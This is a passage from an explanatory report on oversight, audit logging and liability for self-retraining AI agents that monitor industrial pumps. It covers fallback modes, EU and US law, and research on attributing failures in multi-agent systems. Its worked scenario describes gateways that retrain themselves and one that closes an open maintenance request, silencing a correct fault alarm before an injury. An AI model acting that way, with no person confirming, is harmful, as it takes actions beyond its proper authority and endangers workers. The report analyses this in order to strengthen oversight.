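| More than 8 hours | Record data only, while the PLC runs the pump at a preset speed |

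The PLC should use its own clock to time the permission to slow the pump, and restore normal speed when that permission expires. The gateway may keep training a new model during the outage, but it should not install one outside the pre-approved range.

The Australian guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Stopping the agent is usually harmless, but the engineers also have to define a safe state for each machine. That state may be full speed for a cooling pump and is probably off for a pump that fills a tank.

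Staff on site need a way to intervene without the network. One switch should disconnect the agent and leave the PLC in control, and a separate one should stop the machine. Both should be wired directly to the equipment, since a stop button on the gateway's screen would fail along with the gateway. CISA considers emergency access to OT essential and suggests temporary accounts with detailed logging.

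Limits set beforehand provide weaker oversight than a person judging each case, because engineers approve them without knowing every situation in which they will apply. But there may be no time to wait for a person, and CISA warns in its 2025 guidance that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice them. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so the plant's operators should regularly practise running the pumps with the agents switched off.

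## Tracing changes and assigning responsibility

Fixed limits and human oversight make accidents less likely but cannot rule them out. After an accident, investigators have to work out which change caused it, and an injured person has to find out who must pay.

### A failure with several causes

Suppose that pumps 2, 3, 5 and 8 have the new seals, and the plant's engineers have approved in advance any border between 7.5 and 8.5 millimetres a second for them. Events then unfold as follows:

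1. A technician inspects pumps 2, 5 and 8, which are sound, but mistakenly marks pump 3 as sound too. Its bearing is partly worn.
2. Gateway 2 reports that its classifier keeps raising false alarms.
3. Gateway 9, which has computing time to spare, trains version 15 on readings from all four pumps.
4. Ten of the twelve gateways test version 15 and approve it. The group needs eight approvals.
5. Gateway 3 installs version 15, which classifies its pump as healthy, and closes the open maintenance request.
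6. Nine days later the bearing seizes, and a metal fragment injures a worker.

Every gateway followed its program. The accident would probably not have happened if the technician had opened pump 3, if gateway 9 had left out its readings, or if gateway 3 had kept the maintenance request open. At least three events were therefore probably necessary for the accident. No single vote was necessary, because any one of the ten gateways could have voted against version 15 without changing the result.

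Gateways cannot pay compensation, so the responsibility has to fall on people and companies.

| Party | What it could have controlled |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the pumps and gateways | The sensors, an independent shutdown for hot bearings, and whether gateways can retrain at all |
| Model supplier | The original classifier, its stated limits and the recordings for the acceptance test |
| Integrator, the firm that connects the parts | The voting rules, and the rule that lets a gateway close a maintenance request |
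| Plant operator | The approved range, the number of inspections and the decision to allow retraining |
| Maintenance staff | The accuracy of their inspection records |

One company can have several of these roles. For example, a plant operator that writes its own rule for closing maintenance requests also acts as an integrator.

The technician made the most visible mistake, but one wrong entry should not be enough to silence a fault alarm. The integrator and the operator both had more power than the technician to prevent the accident. The integrator could have required a person to confirm the closure, and the operator could have asked for a second inspection.

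### What the record must contain

Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, count an inadequate audit trail as a failure in its own right, because it prevents a later investigation. At the pump plant, investigators would need at least the following:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and its parent | Which version ran on pump 3, and which earlier version did gateway 9 start from? |
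| Training data and labels | Which readings did gateway 9 use, and who marked pump 3 as sound? |
| Messages between gateways | What did gateway 2 report, and which gateways received it? |
| Votes and test results | Which gateways approved version 15, and on which recordings did they test it? |
| Permissions | Who allowed gateway 3 to close maintenance requests? |
| Sensor state | Was the vibration sensor on pump 3 working properly? |
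| Synchronised time | Did the vote come before the installation? |

A model's name should include the fingerprint of its file, the short code that gateways already use to check signatures. Otherwise two gateways could both run a "version 15" with different parameters.

Clock errors can also make events appear in the wrong order. If gateway 3's clock is ten minutes slow, its log may show that it installed version 15 before the vote. A disconnected gateway with an ordinary clock, accurate to about 20 parts in a million, can drift by 1.7 seconds a day. Each entry can include the fingerprint of the entry it responds to, which establishes their order without relying on clocks. An installation record that contains the vote's fingerprint must have come after the vote.

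### Signed append-only logs

In an append-only log, a gateway can add entries but cannot change old ones without leaving a trace. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before:

new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new entry)

The function H calculates the fingerprints, and it is practically impossible to find different data with the same fingerprint. If someone later changed "pump 3 sound" to "pump 3 not inspected", that entry's fingerprint would change, and so would every later one. The gateway also signs each entry with its secret key.

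An attacker who steals the key could rewrite the log from any point and sign it again. Each gateway can make this detectable by sending its latest fingerprint to the others every few minutes. The attacker would then have to alter those copies too. The copies also reveal whether anyone has deleted recent entries.

Storage needs are small unless the plant keeps raw vibration data. The table is based on one entry a minute, with 400 bytes of content and about 100 bytes for the fingerprint and signature.

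| Stored item | One gateway, one year |
|---|---|
| Signed log entries | 263 MB |
| A 200 KB model every week | 10 MB |
| Vibration summaries | 210 MB |
| Raw vibration data | 631 GB |

Twelve gateways need about 6 GB of storage a year without the raw data and 7.6 TB with it. A reasonable compromise is for each gateway to keep the last day's raw data, about 1.7 GB, and save it permanently after an alarm, a vote or an installation.

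### Why an accurate log may not reveal the cause

The log would correctly show that the technician marked pump 3 as sound, but investigators would have to learn from the broken bearing or from the technician that the technician was wrong.

They would also have to work out whether the wrong entry made any difference. Suppose version 15 puts its border halfway between the averages for healthy and worn pumps. Healthy pumps with new seals average 6, the engineers estimate that fully worn ones average 10, and pump 3 averages 8.2.

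| Training data | Average for "healthy" | Border | Result for pump 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pumps, with pump 3 marked as sound | 6.55 | 8.28 | "Healthy" |
| Only pumps 2, 5 and 8 | 6.00 | 8.00 | "Bearing worn" |

Here the wrong entry caused the missed alarm. If pump 3 had averaged 7.9, the log would contain the same events in the same order, but the classifier would have missed the fault even without the wrong entry.

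This comparison takes a few seconds for a classifier with one border. For a neural network, investigators have to restore the parent version and retrain it with and without the suspect data, using the same software. Training involves random choices, so they may need several runs of each. Repeating a language model's diagnosis is even harder, especially if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

### Experiments on finding the decisive mistake

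Researchers have tested whether a program can read the record of a failed task and name the agent and step responsible. Most of these experiments use language-model agents that search the web, write code or answer questions. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues established the problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected 184 failed runs in a test set called Who&When and had people mark the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

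Two methods from 2026 are much better at identifying the step responsible for a failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it spread, and judges which correction would have made the task succeed. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, another misread it four steps later, and the final answer repeated the error. The method correctly identified the misreading as the cause.

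*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result. Its program follows handoffs between agents, as well as distinctive numbers or phrases that recur, and gives a language model mainly the steps it finds this way.

| Method, tested on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 2025 methods with a 2026 language model | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Luo and colleagues | 66.3% | 46.7% |
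| Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Deng and colleagues ran the tests in the first row with the same language model that their own method uses, so most of the method's gain in identifying the right step comes from how it organises the evidence. The method still picks the wrong step nearly half the time.

Luo and colleagues' method was much less accurate on longer records. In 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, it found the exact step in 23.6 percent and came within five steps in 36.2 percent. It had the correct task answers in the Who&When test but not in this one, so length may not explain the whole difference.

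Tests with artificial errors can make a method look far better than it is. *Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failures by replaying a successful run partway and inserting an error. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank steps by their words and character patterns. It found the right step in 90.9 percent of 6,257 such failures, but in only 27.1 percent of 218 natural failures. When they left one agent system out of the training and tested the program on that system, it was right 49.0 percent of the time overall, slightly less than the 49.4 percent achieved by always naming the last step.

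Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found one reason for such high scores. In one of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was therefore right 99.7 percent of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs also scored at least 99.7 percent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when plausible reasoning was added after the error.

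A failure may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service tasks and could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of them. Most of the other failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped before finishing but no single action had made success impossible. A classifier that never raises an alarm about a worn bearing similarly fails by omission.

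People also disagree about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) bases its test on the premise that one failure can have several defensible explanations. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled 220 failures independently, then settled the difficult cases together. They agreed less often on which step was responsible than on which agent was.

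The same study gives good evidence for keeping detailed records. An automated investigator named the right step 30 percent of the time with full records, but 17 percent when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting the investigator rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. A plant should therefore store what each agent received as well as what it sent, and keep old versions in a form that engineers can run.

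Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study the setting closest to a plant's mixture of people, AI and controllers. They inserted faults into 1,918 records of simulated household tasks. Their best model reached an F1 of 0.87 for identifying the party responsible but only about 0.5 for identifying the mechanism behind the fault. A model found the exact moment the fault began in 98 percent of cases when given a data field that revealed it, but in only 22 percent without that field. Zuniga and colleagues have not tested the method on industrial records.

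These programs can shorten an investigation. In 78 percent of 126 natural failures from Who&When, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' program ranked highest included the one marked as the error. That accuracy is useful for deciding where to look first but far too low for assigning blame.

### When the European rules apply

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems, the Machinery Regulation covers machine safety, and the Product Liability Directive determines when a manufacturer must compensate an injured person.

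| Law | Start date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review.

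A pump classifier may be high-risk under the AI Act, depending on its use. The Act lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A classifier that protects a city's water supply may meet this definition, but one that only schedules maintenance at a factory may not.

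The amendment also appears to have changed how the Act applies to machinery. The original Act applied its high-risk duties directly to certain AI safety components in machines. Under the political agreement of May 2026, these duties apply through the Machinery Regulation instead, and the European Commission can add AI requirements under that regulation. Manufacturers will therefore need to follow any additions as well as the regulation itself.

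### Logging, oversight and changes under the AI Act

A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, as must the deployer, here the plant operator. Six months may be too short for faults that take longer to appear. If version 15 had contained a defect that appeared only at winter speeds, the plant could have deleted the record of a spring vote before the accident.

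The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later training. The pseudo-label errors described earlier are an example of this feedback.

Under the Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system complies with the law. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, included it in the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

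This exception resembles the approved range at the pump plant, but in the example the plant's own engineers set the range. If their change was substantial and the provider had not planned it, the plant operator could become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. A plant that wants its gateways to retrain should therefore ask the provider to include the permitted changes in the original assessment.

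After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Gateways that keep retraining could automatically destroy evidence needed for that investigation. After an accident, all retraining should therefore stop, and every version in service should be preserved.

### Self-evolving safety components

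The Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so the manufacturer can't certify them alone. The same requirement applies to systems of this kind built into a machine, but not to the rest of the machine. These systems must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and range of movement.

The regulation also requires records to be kept for longer than the AI Act does. Data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must be kept for a year, and the log of interventions and safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload.

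A fixed shutdown that is separate from the classifier would avoid the special rules for self-evolving components. If the plant let the retrained classifier perform the shutdown, those rules would probably apply. Anyone who makes a substantial modification that the manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's duties. Under the regulation, a modification is generally substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and makes new protective measures necessary.

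### Compensation for an injury

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured worker would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not negligence. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider how its ability to keep learning after sale affects it.

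A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence does not apply if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, control includes changes that others make with the manufacturer's authorisation or consent. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use can become liable as a manufacturer.

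Logs could determine the outcome of a product liability case, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

The plant operator could not use the directive to claim for the broken pump, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. That claim would depend on contracts and national law. A claim for injury can arise up to ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Ten years of logs from the twelve gateways, without raw vibration data, would take up about 58 GB, so storage costs don't justify deleting them after six months.

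### The United States

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to the AI Act. Industrial plants follow workplace safety rules that do not mention learning systems. If the reactor contains enough of certain hazardous chemicals, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety standard applies. It requires the plant to have a written procedure for changes to technology, equipment and operating methods, except like-for-like replacements. The plant must also begin investigating a serious incident within 48 hours and keep the report for five years.

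The standard does not specify whether a retrained classifier counts as a change. A cautious plant operator would treat it as one, because the new version can respond differently to the same reading. American medical device law has a close parallel to the AI Act's predetermined changes. Since 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes in advance.

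Compensation depends mainly on state law. An injured worker usually receives payments through the employer's insurance without proving fault, and in return generally cannot sue the employer. The worker may still sue the manufacturer, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, whereas the European directive defines it as one.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible, in the traditional sense, for some accidents involving learning machines. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it. A learning machine changes its own rules after sale, in response to conditions that its maker cannot foresee. The maker therefore loses control, and the operator does not gain enough control to be responsible instead.

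The pump failure fits part of this description, because nobody chose a border of 8.28 and nobody at the plant knew that version 15 would silence a correct alarm.

The main reply is that people controlled the conditions under which the machine learned. They decided to let the gateways retrain, approved the range from 7.5 to 8.5 and allowed a gateway to close a maintenance request. They could know that a wrong label could lead to a missed fault without predicting the border of 8.28. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people decide how to develop such machines and who will answer for them.

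The reply is convincing for compensation but less so for moral blame. A law can make a company pay for harm from changes it authorised even if it could not foresee the particular accident, and the Product Liability Directive largely does so. But if each company took reasonable care and an unforeseeable combination of changes caused the harm, blaming any one of them would be unfair. Matthias's argument is strongest in these cases, though complicated machines that don't learn can also create them.

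Blame may also fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. At the pump plant, this would be the technician, who had no say in the voting rules or the approved range. Before retraining begins, the plant operator and its suppliers should therefore agree in writing who authorises each kind of change, and give that person the power to stop it.
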